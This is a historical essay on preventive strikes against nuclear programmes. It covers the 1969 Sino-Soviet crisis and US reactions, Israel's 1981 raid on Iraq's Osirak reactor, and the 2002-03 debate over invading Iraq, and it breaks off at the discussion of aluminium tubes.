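Allen Whiting, the China specialist who had questioned the CIA's forecast before China's first test, had since left the government for the University of Michigan. In August 1969 he saw secret intelligence on the Soviet build-up and became alarmed. A few days after the Tielieketi clash he briefed Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, in California. Kissinger asked for something in writing to show Nixon, and Whiting stayed up all night writing it.

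In his 16 August report, Whiting saw "an increasing probability of a Soviet attack on China", presumably to destroy its nuclear capability. He suggested ways to discourage a wider war and reassure China that the United States was not conspiring with Moscow. He also argued that China now needed a relationship with Washington to balance the Soviets. According to Burr, the briefing led to secret planning for a Sino-Soviet war and strongly influenced Kissinger's thinking about an opening to China.

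The American intelligence agencies had already given a milder warning in a *National Intelligence Estimate* (NIE), their joint written judgment, which they completed on 12 August and the State Department later published. They did not think a Soviet strike on China's nuclear and missile sites likely, but they saw "some chance" that Moscow would think it could carry one out without starting a long war. They also described a Soviet version of the window argument, in which the growth of China's nuclear force gave Soviet leaders reason to think the best time to attack was "soon, rather than several years hence". The CIA put the main conclusions in a brief for Nixon the day after the agencies approved the estimate. The White House therefore had some warning before Whiting arrived, but he seems to have been the one who made Kissinger take it seriously.

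On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working under cover as second secretary of the Soviet embassy, had lunch with William Stearman, a Vietnam expert in the State Department's intelligence bureau. Davydov asked him "point blank" what the United States would do if the Soviet Union attacked and destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman, surprised, replied that he could not predict exactly, but that his government would view a major conflict with "considerable concern" and would certainly want to stay out of it. Davydov also said that the Soviets had meant the recent ambush in Xinjiang to show the Chinese that they could not "get away with" provocations.

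The State Department put the odds of a Soviet strike at "substantially less than fifty-fifty". Its analysts argued that Moscow could not be sure of destroying all of China's nuclear weapons, that China could rebuild, and that a raid might set off a long or even all-out war. On 10 September Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon that Davydov was most unlikely to know of any high-level decision, and that his questions were probably "curiosities rather than signals".

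Two days later Kissinger wrote on a memorandum from his staff that he disagreed with this analysis. He noted that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly", but added that this did not mean they intended to attack. He and Rogers were therefore closer on the odds than the note suggests. They disagreed about whether Davydov had spoken only for himself, and Kissinger was probably right that he had not. That summer Moscow had asked the Communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy how they would react to a nuclear attack on China. In April the son-in-law of Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin had taken part in a conversation in Boston in which the Soviet visitors said that Moscow would eventually have to destroy China's arsenal. The department's odds were not very reassuring either, because "less than fifty-fifty" could mean one chance in three.

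### Planning or intimidation

Davydov may have been testing American reactions to a real plan, or he may have been helping to frighten China into negotiating. In June the Soviets had moved bombers to Mongolia and Siberia, where the crews practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. In late August American intelligence noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped its normal flights, which can be a sign of preparation for an attack. Kissinger later called the pause at least "a brutal warning". American analysts thought a conventional air raid would be Moscow's most attractive military option.

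A division chief at the CIA, however, wrote that he and his colleagues never saw the large reinforcements that Soviet border units needed to reach full strength. Bombers could have attacked the plants without these troops, but the Soviets would have wanted them for the ground war that Ogarkov is said to have feared, and striking before they arrived would have been rash.

The argument that Moscow was trying to intimidate China starts with its requests for border talks. In mid-March Soviet radio told Chinese listeners in Mandarin about the power of Soviet nuclear rockets, and Moscow then denied having threatened anyone. It formally proposed talks on 29 March, 11 April and in June. China ignored the first two proposals. In May it demanded that Moscow first admit that the old border treaties were "unequal", which the Soviets had refused to do in 1964. In the summer the Soviet threats became more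 specific.

Anyone planning a surprise attack would also have good reason to keep it secret, and Soviet officials raised the subject with so many people that China was bound to find out. This argument isn't conclusive, because the Americans sounded out Moscow in 1963, when Kennedy really was interested in a strike. But they asked Khrushchev himself, in private, and he could have agreed to help, whereas the Vietnam expert approached over lunch had no authority to agree to anything.

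If Moscow's aim was to force talks, it was making a conditional threat, but its military preparations could still have been real. Practice raids make a threat more believable, and they would also have been useful if the threat had failed.

#### The meeting at Beijing airport

In early September Kosygin went to Hanoi for the funeral of the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh and asked the Vietnamese to propose a meeting to China. Mao took several days to agree, and by then Kosygin had flown as far as Soviet Central Asia. He turned back and met Premier Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport on 11 September. The Chinese did not invite him beyond the airport.

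Zhou asked about the rumours of an attack. He said Moscow must know how small China's nuclear capability was, and that China was busy with problems at home. He warned that if the Soviet Union destroyed the nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and "would fight to the bitter end". Chinese leaders had little faith in their few missiles and were relying on the size of their army and population. Kosygin assured Zhou that the Soviets did not want war, but he never specifically ruled out a nuclear strike.

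American analysts did not know what the two premiers had said. They argued, in a CIA analysis that Kissinger sent to Nixon with his memorandum *Kosygin's Mission to Peking*, that Kosygin had probably not come to deliver an ultimatum, because the Soviets could have given one to a Chinese diplomat in Moscow. They thought he more likely wanted to tell the Chinese they were in no immediate danger but could expect a strong reaction to further trouble on the border. The record of the conversation fits this fairly well. Five days after the meeting, Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, wrote in a London newspaper that the world would learn of any attack on China's nuclear test site only afterwards. The Soviets seem to have wanted to keep up the pressure until China agreed to formal talks.

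#### Fear in China

In July four Chinese marshals judged a major war with the Soviet Union unlikely in the foreseeable future. Mao had asked them to study the international situation, according to *All Under the Heaven Is Great Chaos*, Chen and Wilson's annotated collection of Chinese documents. By late August the leadership was preparing for war. Gerson attributes much of this change to CIA director Richard Helms, who told reporters on 27 August that Moscow had been sounding out Communist governments about a strike. Gerson writes that Helms's remarks convinced Chinese leaders that the threat was serious, and that they immediately ordered preparations for air defence and evacuation.

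Helms's disclosure probably did not start the mobilisation, though it may have strengthened Chinese fears. The first Chinese order was also dated 27 August, and because Beijing was twelve hours ahead of Washington, it almost certainly came before the newspapers printed what Helms had said. Zhou had told a Pakistani visitor weeks earlier that he feared a preemptive attack, and the Tielieketi ambush had shocked Mao. Mao also had domestic reasons for mobilising. A second order, on 28 August, told feuding political factions to stop fighting and workers to return to their jobs.

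After China agreed that formal talks would begin on 20 October, its leaders became more frightened. They suspected the talks were a cover for an attack, as Japan's diplomacy had been before Pearl Harbor. In mid-October Mao left Beijing for Wuhan, Defence Minister Lin Biao went to Suzhou, and other leaders moved to shelters west of the capital. On 18 October Lin put China's nuclear missile force on alert, the only time China is known to have done so. His order included a type of missile not yet in service. He refused to sleep until the plane carrying the Soviet negotiators had landed.

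Mao and Lin evidently believed an attack was coming, but the evacuation is weak evidence that Moscow planned one. They had no reliable intelligence of an attack, and they grew more suspicious when earlier dates on which they had expected one passed quietly. If Moscow had meant only to force talks, it had already succeeded by then, and had frightened the Chinese far more than it needed to. That fear was dangerous because, if Soviet intelligence had noticed Chinese missile crews preparing to launch, Soviet commanders could for the first time have argued for a preemptive strike.

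China's two nuclear tests in late September are even harder to interpret. Some scholars see them as a warning to Moscow, but China delayed announcing them and its press barely mentioned them. Kissinger told Nixon that the first, an underground explosion, mattered because it showed technical progress, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the tests.

The talks began on time, and China no longer insisted that Moscow first call the treaties unequal. CIA analysts concluded that Beijing had "flinched". The immediate danger passed, though the two countries took decades to reach a final border agreement.

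This outcome is the best evidence that the Soviet threats were meant to intimidate. Moscow stopped threatening China once it had secured talks, although China kept all its missiles and went on building more. A government determined to disarm China would have gained nothing from discussing river islands. The available documents don't rule out that some Soviet leaders wanted a strike and gave up the idea because they feared a long war, as Shevchenko's story implies. But the documents make it likely that the armed forces prepared for a strike while the Politburo mainly wanted China to negotiate. The same CIA division chief thought that if war came, the most likely cause would be "blind stumbling" after another border clash.

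### The alleged American nuclear threat

In 2010 the Chinese historian Liu Chenshan gave a more dramatic explanation in a Chinese history magazine. He wrote that the Soviet Union had been on the brink of a nuclear attack on China and had asked the United States to stay neutral. In his account, Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Nixon had signed a secret order to prepare a nuclear reprisal against more than 130 Soviet cities and bases, and Moscow then backed down. The Telegraph's *USSR planned nuclear attack on China in 1969, claims Chinese historian* brought the story to a much wider audience.

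Gerson found no support for this claim in the American archives. Nixon's advisers were discussing how to stay neutral. An interagency group that planned for a Sino-Soviet war recommended avoiding involvement as far as possible. Its only proposal for American nuclear forces was to raise their alert level if the Soviets used nuclear weapons on China. Kissinger wanted to lean towards China, mostly through trade and diplomacy, but he said in November that supporting China outright "would be practically to declare war on the USSR".

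On 28 August William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, wrote to him that a limited war between the Soviet Union and China would be "by no means a disaster" for the United States and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Kissinger called the paper first-rate. Academic consultants to the State Department disagreed and warned that a Soviet attack would strengthen Mao and unsettle Asia and Europe.

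Kissinger's memorandum to Nixon of 29 September is especially hard to reconcile with Liu's story. Kissinger worried that Moscow was using its questions to suggest that Washington would quietly accept an attack. He proposed that American diplomats say they deplored reports of a Soviet plan to strike. Nixon approved, but it is unclear whether the instruction went out. If Kissinger had already threatened to destroy 130 cities, Moscow could hardly have thought that the United States would not mind, and such a mild statement would have been unnecessary.

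Kissinger could have spoken to Dobrynin without leaving an American record, but then there should be a Soviet one. Dobrynin's account of a private talk with Kissinger that summer, *Memorandum of conversation* (Dobrynin, 1969), went to every member of the Politburo, and a threat of nuclear war would surely have gone to them too. In his foreword to *Soviet-American Relations*, a collection of both governments' records, Kissinger remarks that Dobrynin's reports from 1969 to 1971 mention China less often than his own do. Kissinger had his own reputation to consider, but an ambassador would not have left an ultimatum out of his reports.

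American nuclear forces did go on a largely secret alert that October, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff called a readiness test and the US State Department has since documented. The alert is weak support for Liu, because historians usually explain it as an attempt to make Moscow put pressure on North Vietnam, and it began a month after Kosygin and Zhou had met.

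## Israel and the Osirak reactor, 1981

American and Soviet leaders each considered bombing China's nuclear plants but held back. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, went ahead with a similar attack on Iraq. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that French companies were building near Baghdad. Rafael Eitan, the chief of staff of Israel's armed forces, had pressed for the raid. Yitzhak Hofi, head of the foreign intelligence service Mossad, and Yehoshua Saguy, head of military intelligence, had opposed it. The raid was preventive, though many accounts call it preemptive.

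### The reactor and its safeguards

In late 1974 Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, the type that had made plutonium for French bombs. The reactor would have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq a copy of Osiris, a fairly large research reactor near Paris, along with a small training reactor. Italy supplied "hot cells", shielded rooms where technicians can handle radioactive material and extract plutonium from it.

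The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, describes two ways Iraq might have made plutonium at the reactor. The more efficient way was to remove some of the parts that reflect neutrons, put 15 to 20 uranium elements into the core and surround the core with a uranium blanket. Neutrons from the fuel would have turned some of the blanket into plutonium. The less efficient way was to irradiate uranium in a hall underneath the reactor.

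Iraq might also have made a bomb from the reactor fuel itself, uranium enriched to 93 per cent. Israel Defense's *Operation Opera*, by the former intelligence analyst Rafael Ofek, puts a full core at about 13 kilograms, close to what a weapon needs. France offered a substitute called Caramel, enriched to about 7 per cent, but Iraq rejected it. Caramel was not yet commercially available, and in 1980 France delivered about 12 kilograms of the original fuel.

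Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect the reactor every two to four weeks. French technicians would be there all the time. Reiter writes that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. It would also have required far more fuel than research did, and France could have stopped supplying that fuel.

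Some critics had little faith in these safeguards. In *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, a former IAEA official complained that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq since 1976, and that they had to give notice of their visits. Iraq kept inspectors out for several months after an Iranian air raid in 1980, but some French technicians still had access to the fuel, and the IAEA later accounted for all of it. Gruemm, in *Safeguards and Tamuz*, replied for the agency that it had not yet detected a diversion or raised a false alarm. That record gave little assurance about Osirak, because the reactor had never started.

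The safeguards would probably have exposed secret plutonium production. They offered less protection if Iraq saved up several loads of fuel enriched to 93 per cent and then expelled the foreigners. The amount and kind of fuel France delivered therefore mattered at least as much as how often the inspectors came.

### One year or ten

Reiter collected estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made if Iraq had evaded inspection. The last column shows how long it would have taken to make 5 kilograms, the minimum for a very sophisticated bomb. In the first four rows, that time is 5 kilograms divided by the estimated production rate.

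| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to a bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, in late 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| An IAEA official | Not given | 4 years |
| US Congressional Research Service, after the raid | Not given | 10 to 30 years |

Iraq would then have needed more time to build a weapon. But in the autumn of 1980, Israeli ministers had an intelligence report that Iraq might start making two or three small bombs within a year, according to Time's *Attack*. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995) recounts other estimates at the time that put an Iraqi bomb five to ten years away.

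The American government's position before the raid was less clear than a White House summary later made it seem. In October 1979, CIA analysts called their own judgments about Iraq's programme "largely speculative" in a memorandum (CIA, 1979). In December 1980 the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, told Begin that experts in both countries basically agreed about Iraq's progress and differed only slightly about when it could explode a bomb. He also said that Washington had "no hard evidence" that Iraq intended to build one, though the programme was bigger than Iraq seemed to need. A week after the raid, the White House aide Douglas Feith drafted a summary of that meeting for President Ronald Reagan in *Diplomatic Background to Israeli Raid on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (1981). He mentioned that the experts agreed, but not that Lewis had said Washington lacked hard evidence of Iraq's intent.

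Begin was right that Saddam Hussein wanted an atomic weapon. In September 1975 Saddam publicly called the French deal the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and in December 1979, according to Reiter, he ordered his scientists to build one. Israel's estimate of how much this reactor could help him was much less sound. Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, later called the idea of making plutonium there in secret "delusional". His colleague Khidhir Hamza claimed in 1998 that Iraq had expected to fool the inspectors, but said in 2003 that cheating with that reactor would have been difficult.

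### Diplomacy and sabotage

Israel protested to France about the reactor from 1975. In *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2005), the American fighter pilot Peter Ford lists more than a dozen Israeli approaches to French officials, who kept giving the same assurances. In July 1980 the French ambassador told Foreign Minister Yitzhak Shamir that it would be lunacy for Iraq to bomb Israel, because thousands of Arabs would die too.

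In April 1979 saboteurs blew up the reactor's core in a warehouse near Toulon, days before it was due to leave for Iraq. In June 1980 someone killed Yahia el-Meshad, an Egyptian scientist working for Iraq, in his Paris hotel room. French officials suspected Mossad in both cases. Time reported that the Toulon explosion delayed delivery by two years, and Ofek points out that Israel received its first F-16s in the meantime.

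Begin also asked the United States for help. On 17 July 1980 he sent President Jimmy Carter an emotional appeal to stop further uranium shipments to Iraq. Lewis warned his superiors that Israel might act within six months, possibly with an air strike. When he brought Begin a reassuring answer in August, Begin replied, "Israel does not intend to rely on promises." Lewis recounted these talks to Washington two days after the raid in a now declassified cable, *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (Lewis, 1981).

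On 30 September 1980, a week into the Iran-Iraq war, two Iranian jets attacked the reactor, doing little damage but scaring away the French and Italian technicians for several months. Samuel Lewis, the US ambassador to Israel, came to believe that Israel had planned its own strike for that week and called it off. He wanted to keep briefing Prime Minister Menachem Begin every two or three months, but the talks lapsed after their December meeting. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* concludes that the incoming Reagan administration lost or dismissed Lewis's warnings, and that Begin probably took the administration's silence for consent.

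### The case for a raid

By mid-1981 Begin's most urgent argument was that the reactor was about to start. Military intelligence expected it to be running by July. Bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material, and Israeli officials worried about harming people nearby and about the political damage to Israel. Lewis had "no doubt" that Eitan and Agriculture Minister Ariel Sharon had spent months telling Begin that diplomacy was failing and that he would lose his chance once the reactor was "hot". Lewis was inferring this, since he was not in the room, but Eitan had told the American General David Jones in December that Iraq's programme was the most serious threat Israel faced.

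American planners had drawn a similar line in 1963, when they treated a running reactor at Baotou as off limits. An attack would do more harm once the Iraqi reactor started up, whether an Iraqi bomb was one year away or ten. Begin therefore didn't need to settle which estimate was right to argue that Israel had to act by July. Someone who believed the longer estimates could answer that Israel still had years to persuade France to change the fuel or withdraw.

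Begin also compared an Iraqi bomb to the Holocaust, in which his parents and most of his family had died. Eitan recalled him insisting that he would not let "a second Holocaust" happen in his time. Moshe Nissim, then a minister, wrote that Begin kept telling the cabinet that the raid would save thousands of Israeli children. Begin didn't think any Israeli government could take the risk that Saddam would use such a bomb, even if an attack was unlikely.

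### Technical and diplomatic objections

Hofi and Saguy doubted that the reactor would give Iraq a bomb, according to the South China Morning Post's *Could Israel launch another nuclear reactor raid*. Uzi Eilam, who headed Israel's Atomic Energy Commission and whom Al-Monitor (2014) ranks among the country's most respected security experts, also opposed the raid. Some ministers relied on expert advice that the reactor was unsuitable for making a bomb. The raid's leader, Ze'ev Raz, told The Jewish Press (2007) that Shimon Peres, the Labour opposition leader in 1981, was still citing nuclear experts who said the same.

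Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin, Interior Minister Yosef Burg and Education Minister Zevulun Hammer objected mainly because they feared damaging relations with the United States. Saguy's service warned in a briefing paper that Washington might stop selling Israel arms. Nissim remembered other ministers predicting that the Arab states would unite, that peace with Egypt would suffer, and that someone would destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in retaliation. These testimonies, which Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations* summarises, date from 2003 and come from people who had supported the raid, so they may make the opponents' case sound more alarmist than it did in 1980.

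Ezer Weizman helped plan the raid but later opposed it. As defence minister in 1977, he asked the air force whether it could bomb a target as far away as Osirak, and in early 1980 he chose an air raid over a ground attack. He then suspended the operation, and in May he resigned after quarrelling with Begin. JTA's *Behind the Headlines the Unofficial Information Network* (1981) reported that, from outside the government, he called the plan "adventurist" and lobbied ministers against it.

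The intelligence chiefs were qualified to judge whether Iraq could get a bomb from the reactor, and the later testimony of Iraqi scientists mostly supports their doubts. Foreign reactions were much harder to forecast. Begin had no consensus among military officers to rely on either. Eitan let the General Staff and intelligence officers speak freely, and recalled that they split about evenly.

### How Begin won the cabinet

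After Weizman, who had been sceptical of the raid, resigned as defence minister, Begin ran the ministry himself. In October 1980 he twice asked the cabinet to consider an attack. At the first meeting, on 14 October, he favoured one but wanted more talks with the French and Americans. Israel's ambassador in Washington then reported that Iraq had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than twice Reiter's later figure for the French delivery. Begin called an emergency meeting and asked the cabinet to agree in principle to destroy the reactor. The cabinet agreed by ten votes to six.

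David Ivry, who commanded the air force, said that ministers approved the principle before hearing the detailed briefings. That order helped Begin because he could ask hesitant ministers to accept the aim before they had to accept a date. Ivry also said that an air force chief can in practice veto a raid by calling it too risky, and that he had told the government this one was feasible. According to Al Arabiya's *Prime Minister Netanyahu can't fly solo in Israel to attack Iran*, only one minister held out when the ministers voted. That figure doesn't match the October count and may refer to a later vote.

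Begin still postponed the raid repeatedly. He cancelled it in November 1980 because the foreign technicians had left and work seemed to have stopped, and again in February after Yadin objected. According to Eitan, Yadin changed his mind when the cabinet heard that France was about to ship 90 kilograms of enriched fuel rods. The news made waiting look more dangerous, though it did not resolve Yadin's worry about the United States. In May a committee of ministers let Begin choose the date.

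On 7 June, Begin called his ministers to his house when the planes were already in the air. A news agency report from that week, *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (Kroeger, 1981), says most of them were learning of the raid for the first time. But they had voted on the raid months before, so only the date can have been new to them. In 2021 Israel declassified files that include the government's 1980 decision to plan the attack, according to Israel Hayom's *40 years after Osirak raid, IDF reveals Ilan Ramon's reservations, rare schematics* (2021).

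### Peres's letter and the election

Begin had earlier planned the raid for 10 May, the day of the final round of France's presidential election. Peres found out and, calling it his "supreme civic duty", urged him in a secret letter not to go ahead. He warned that Israel would be as isolated as a shrub in the desert. Peres expected the Socialist François Mitterrand to win and to make the reactor useless for weapons. Begin postponed the raid, and Mitterrand won.

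Peres may have been right about Mitterrand. By December 1981 France was insisting that any rebuilt reactor use Caramel fuel. But it took that position after the raid, and nobody can know whether it would have imposed the same condition on a paying customer whose reactor was already finished.

Israelis were due to vote on 30 June, and Begin's opponents accused him of bombing Iraq to win the election. Ford thinks domestic politics was Begin's main reason for ordering the strike. Lewis wrote more cautiously that electoral considerations were "not totally absent", and thought Begin might also have wanted to warn Syria to remove its missiles from Lebanon. Nissim denied that the election influenced Begin's decision, but agreed that Begin feared a Labour government would shelve the plan.

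Ford's explanation does not fit the original decision. Begin won the cabinet vote in October 1980 and first planned to attack that November, when the next election was still a year away. It fits the June date better, but Time reported that Begin had just received two warnings that the reactor could start in the first week of July. A successful raid in June would help him at the polls and destroy the reactor before it started or Peres took office, so the timing can't show which reason mattered more. Begin's use of Peres's letter is clearer evidence of electioneering. After the raid he gave it to a parliamentary committee and claimed that Peres had opposed the attack in principle, though the letter was so vague that it was hard to tell whether he had. Begin's party won narrowly, after tax cuts that had also improved its chances.

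### The reaction abroad

The F-16s hit the reactor in less than two minutes and all returned safely. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021). Israeli military intelligence wanted to blame Iran, but Begin announced the raid and asked, "What are we, thieves in the night?"

Reagan wrote in his diary that he believed Armageddon was near. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger reportedly said that Begin must have lost control of his senses, according to British files described in The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel's raid on Osirak*. The United States suspended deliveries of F-16s because Israel had promised to use them only in self-defence. Within about a week the administration softened its response. Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed to condemn Israel harshly but limit the punishment, and National Security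 Adviser Richard Allen told Reagan that he did not have to decide whether Israel had broken American law. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* links the change partly to officials' discovery that the Carter administration had known a raid was likely. Reagan released the planes in August.

The United States also voted for the Security Council resolution that strongly condemned Israel. The resolution called the raid a "serious threat" to the IAEA's entire safeguards system (London Review of Books, 1991). In September, IAEA members voted 51 to 8, with 27 abstentions, to condemn the attack and suspend technical aid to Israel (JTA, *Israel Condemns the IAEA for Decision to Suspend Technical Aid*).

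Israel claimed self-defence. Its supporters added that Iraq had never signed an armistice after the 1948 war, and Iraqi officials had told the Americans in August 1980 that Iraq and Israel were still at war. But Time magazine found almost no legal experts who thought an Iraqi bomb was an imminent danger, whether it was one year away or ten.

Opponents of the strike had rightly expected American anger but overestimated how long it would last. No lasting embargo followed, nobody bombed Dimona, and Egypt agreed in September to resume talks with Israel. The strike probably hurt the United States more than Israel. On 1 July, the US intelligence community's *Implications of Israeli Attack on Iraq* (1981) warned that Washington would find it harder to bring Arabs and Israelis to the negotiating table.

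### The Begin Doctrine

The Israeli government's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981) justified the raid by saying that Osirak was designed to make atomic bombs for use against Israel. It vowed at the end that Israel would never let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against its people. Commentators later called this the Begin Doctrine. Ford traces the idea to late 1977, when Begin told his cabinet that no hostile state in the region could be allowed to threaten Israel with nuclear weapons.

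Begin's public vow turned his cabinet's disputed decision into a standing policy. It could not bind his successors, but it made tolerating a hostile neighbour's nuclear programme more embarrassing for them and gave that neighbour reason to expect a strike. It did not address the questions that had divided his advisers, such as how close the enemy had to be to a bomb and how good the evidence had to be. Ivry, who had planned the raid, was more cautious about what such attacks could achieve. "You cannot eliminate an idea, a national will," he said in a 2005 interview published by Dawn, though he thought military action could delay a nuclear programme.

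## The United States and Iraq, 2002 to 2003

The American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 went much further than Israel's 1981 raid, which lasted minutes and destroyed one reactor. The invasion removed Saddam Hussein's government and led to years of occupation. President George W. Bush said he was acting to disarm Iraq, which he believed had chemical and biological weapons and was again trying to build nuclear ones. American investigators later concluded that Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

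Bush's officials called this preemption. In the National Security Strategy of September 2002, they argued that the idea of an imminent threat had to change, because terrorists and rogue states might attack without warning. But American intelligence agencies did not expect an Iraqi attack. In a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) that October, they judged that Iraq had no nuclear weapon and probably could not make one until 2007 to 2009, unless it got bomb fuel from abroad. They also thought Saddam was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for now, because discovery of Iraq's role would give Washington a better reason for war. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* contains excerpts from the estimate.

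The invasion of Iraq was preventive. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that Washington's main motive was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, which would have shifted power quickly in Iraq's favour. Formal models also explain preventive war as a response to this kind of shift.

### The case for invading

Kenneth Pollack made the most detailed public case for invading Iraq. He had analysed the Persian Gulf for the CIA and directed Gulf policy on President Bill Clinton's National Security Council staff. He argued for an invasion in *Foreign Affairs* in early 2002, and according to the review *Reluctant hawk*, the article helped make a military solution respectable among foreign policy experts. Pollack thought only a full invasion would overthrow Saddam, whereas some hawks hoped Iraqi exiles could do it without one. He expanded his argument in *The Threatening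 Storm*, published that September.

Since 1991 the United States had relied on containment, a combination of UN weapons inspections, economic sanctions and the threat of air strikes. Musings on Iraq's *Pollack, Kenneth, The Threatening Storm, The United States and Iraq* (2023) recounts Pollack's argument that containment was failing. The inspectors had left in 1998, and Iraq was evading the sanctions. The intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq's illicit oil income had grown from $580 million in 1998 to about $3 billion in 2002. Pollack thought Saddam was nearly certain to get nuclear weapons eventually.

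Pollack (2002), in *Why Iraq Can't Be Deterred*, disagreed with the many people who accepted that containment was failing but thought deterrence could replace it. They believed Saddam would not risk an American nuclear reply. Pollack called Saddam "unintentionally suicidal" because he misjudged his chances and his advisers were afraid to correct him. In 1974 Saddam attacked the Kurds, expecting Iran not to help them, and had to give Iran territory to avoid an invasion. In 1980 he attacked Iran, thinking its new government would collapse. In 1991 he refused to leave Kuwait because he thought the Americans would not attack, or would lose if they did.

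Before the 1991 Gulf War, the United States threatened Iraq with the "severest consequences" if it used weapons of mass destruction, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields or carried out terrorist attacks on America. Saddam destroyed the oil fields and sent hit squads anyway. He did not use chemical weapons, but Pollack suggested that this was because he had expected to win without them and then lost too quickly to use them, not because the threat had deterred him. Iraqi defectors reported that Saddam regretted invading Kuwait before he had a nuclear bomb. Pollack concluded that the choice was "war now or war later", and that the later war would be nuclear.

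Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, needed much less certainty. According to the 9/11 Commission, he wrote six days after the attacks of September 2001 that even a 10 per cent chance that Saddam was involved would justify giving top priority to eliminating the threat, though he thought the real odds were far higher. Odds of one in ten can justify a war only if it requires a small commitment, and an occupation as large as the army chief of staff expected would have required much better odds. Wolfowitz expected a fairly small commitment. In February 2003 he told Congress that the general's estimate of several hundred thousand occupation troops was far too high.

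In August 2002, Vice-President Dick Cheney told a veterans' convention that there was no doubt Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. He warned that new inspections would only create false comfort, and that doing nothing was riskier than acting.

### The case for containment

Brent Scowcroft had been national security adviser to Bush's father and was a friend of the family. His article "Don't Attack Saddam" appeared in *The Wall Street Journal* on 15 August 2002. A *New York Times* editorial, reprinted in UPI's *What U.S. newspapers are saying* (2002), compared it to "a cannon shot across the White House lawn".

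Scowcroft agreed that Saddam was a menace who wanted weapons of mass destruction. But he saw little evidence that Saddam was targeting the United States, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Voices of Caution*. He argued that Saddam wanted to dominate his region and had little reason to share his weapons with terrorists, who might use them for their own purposes and leave him to face the retaliation. Scowcroft's main objection, quoted in Dawn's *Ex-US generals oppose Iraq action*, was that war would "seriously jeopardize, if not destroy" the campaign against terrorism, because the campaign needed help from other governments and they opposed an attack.

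He also warned that Saddam, with nothing left to lose, might fire chemical or biological weapons at Israel. The intelligence agencies similarly judged in the October NIE that Saddam would probably use such weapons once he thought he had irretrievably lost control, and that he might even help Islamist terrorists attack the United States as a last act of revenge. The agencies had low confidence in these forecasts, but if the forecasts were right, an invasion could cause the attack it was supposed to prevent.

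Scowcroft proposed instead demanding inspections anywhere in Iraq, at any time and without notice. He argued that the case for war would be much stronger if Saddam refused, or if compelling evidence showed that he had acquired a nuclear capability. *Brent Scowcroft Is Wrong*, a reply by an advocate of war, argued that the September 2001 attacks had shown the danger of waiting for the best moment to remove a threat.

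On 26 September, the day Pollack's article on deterrence came out, 33 scholars of international relations published a $30,000 advertisement in *The New York Times*. *War with Iraq Is Not in America's National Interest* (2002) called for "vigilant containment", and for an invasion if Iraq threatened to attack America or its allies. The scholars warned that war would divert resources from the fight against al-Qaida and increase anti-Americanism, as the Minnesota Daily's *Scholars, professors question Bush's military action policy* reported. They also expected that the United States would have to police a deeply divided country for years. Few of them were pacifists, and John Mearsheimer, who had organised the advertisement with Stephen Walt and Shibley Telhami, called the signers "hard-nosed" in a *Letter to President Bush from University of Chicago Political Science Professors* (2003).

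Mearsheimer and Walt (2003), in *Keeping Saddam Hussein in a Box*, described the choice as "containment or preventive war". They examined the same wars as Pollack but judged Saddam more calculating than he did. Their longer essay, Prospect's *An unnecessary war* (2003), points out that Iran's revolutionary government was trying to overthrow Saddam in 1980, and that before he invaded Kuwait the American ambassador had told him Washington took no position on his dispute with Kuwait. He had used poison gas on Iranians and Kurds, who could not retaliate in kind, but not on American troops. Mearsheimer and Walt doubted that a few nuclear bombs would let him blackmail a country that could destroy him, or that he would give one to terrorists and trust that Washington would never trace it.

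Each side explained part of the record better than the other did. Pollack was right that Saddam often misjudged how others would react. But Saddam thought he could win the wars he started in 1974, 1980 and 1990, so they don't show that he would have used a nuclear weapon knowing that the United States could destroy him. The closest case was the 1991 war, when he held back the weapons most likely to provoke a nuclear response.

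In a Belfer Center paper, Mearsheimer and Walt also argued that moderates who wanted to use the threat of war to restore inspections had accepted the hawks' belief that Saddam could not be deterred. These moderates helped to pass a resolution authorising force, although many hoped that Bush would never use it.

### The aluminium tubes

The only physical evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme was a shipment of aluminium tubes. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a uranium gas in a tube, or rotor, so fast that the heavier atoms gather near the wall. In early 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a strong alloy called 7075-T6. In April the CIA reported that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program".

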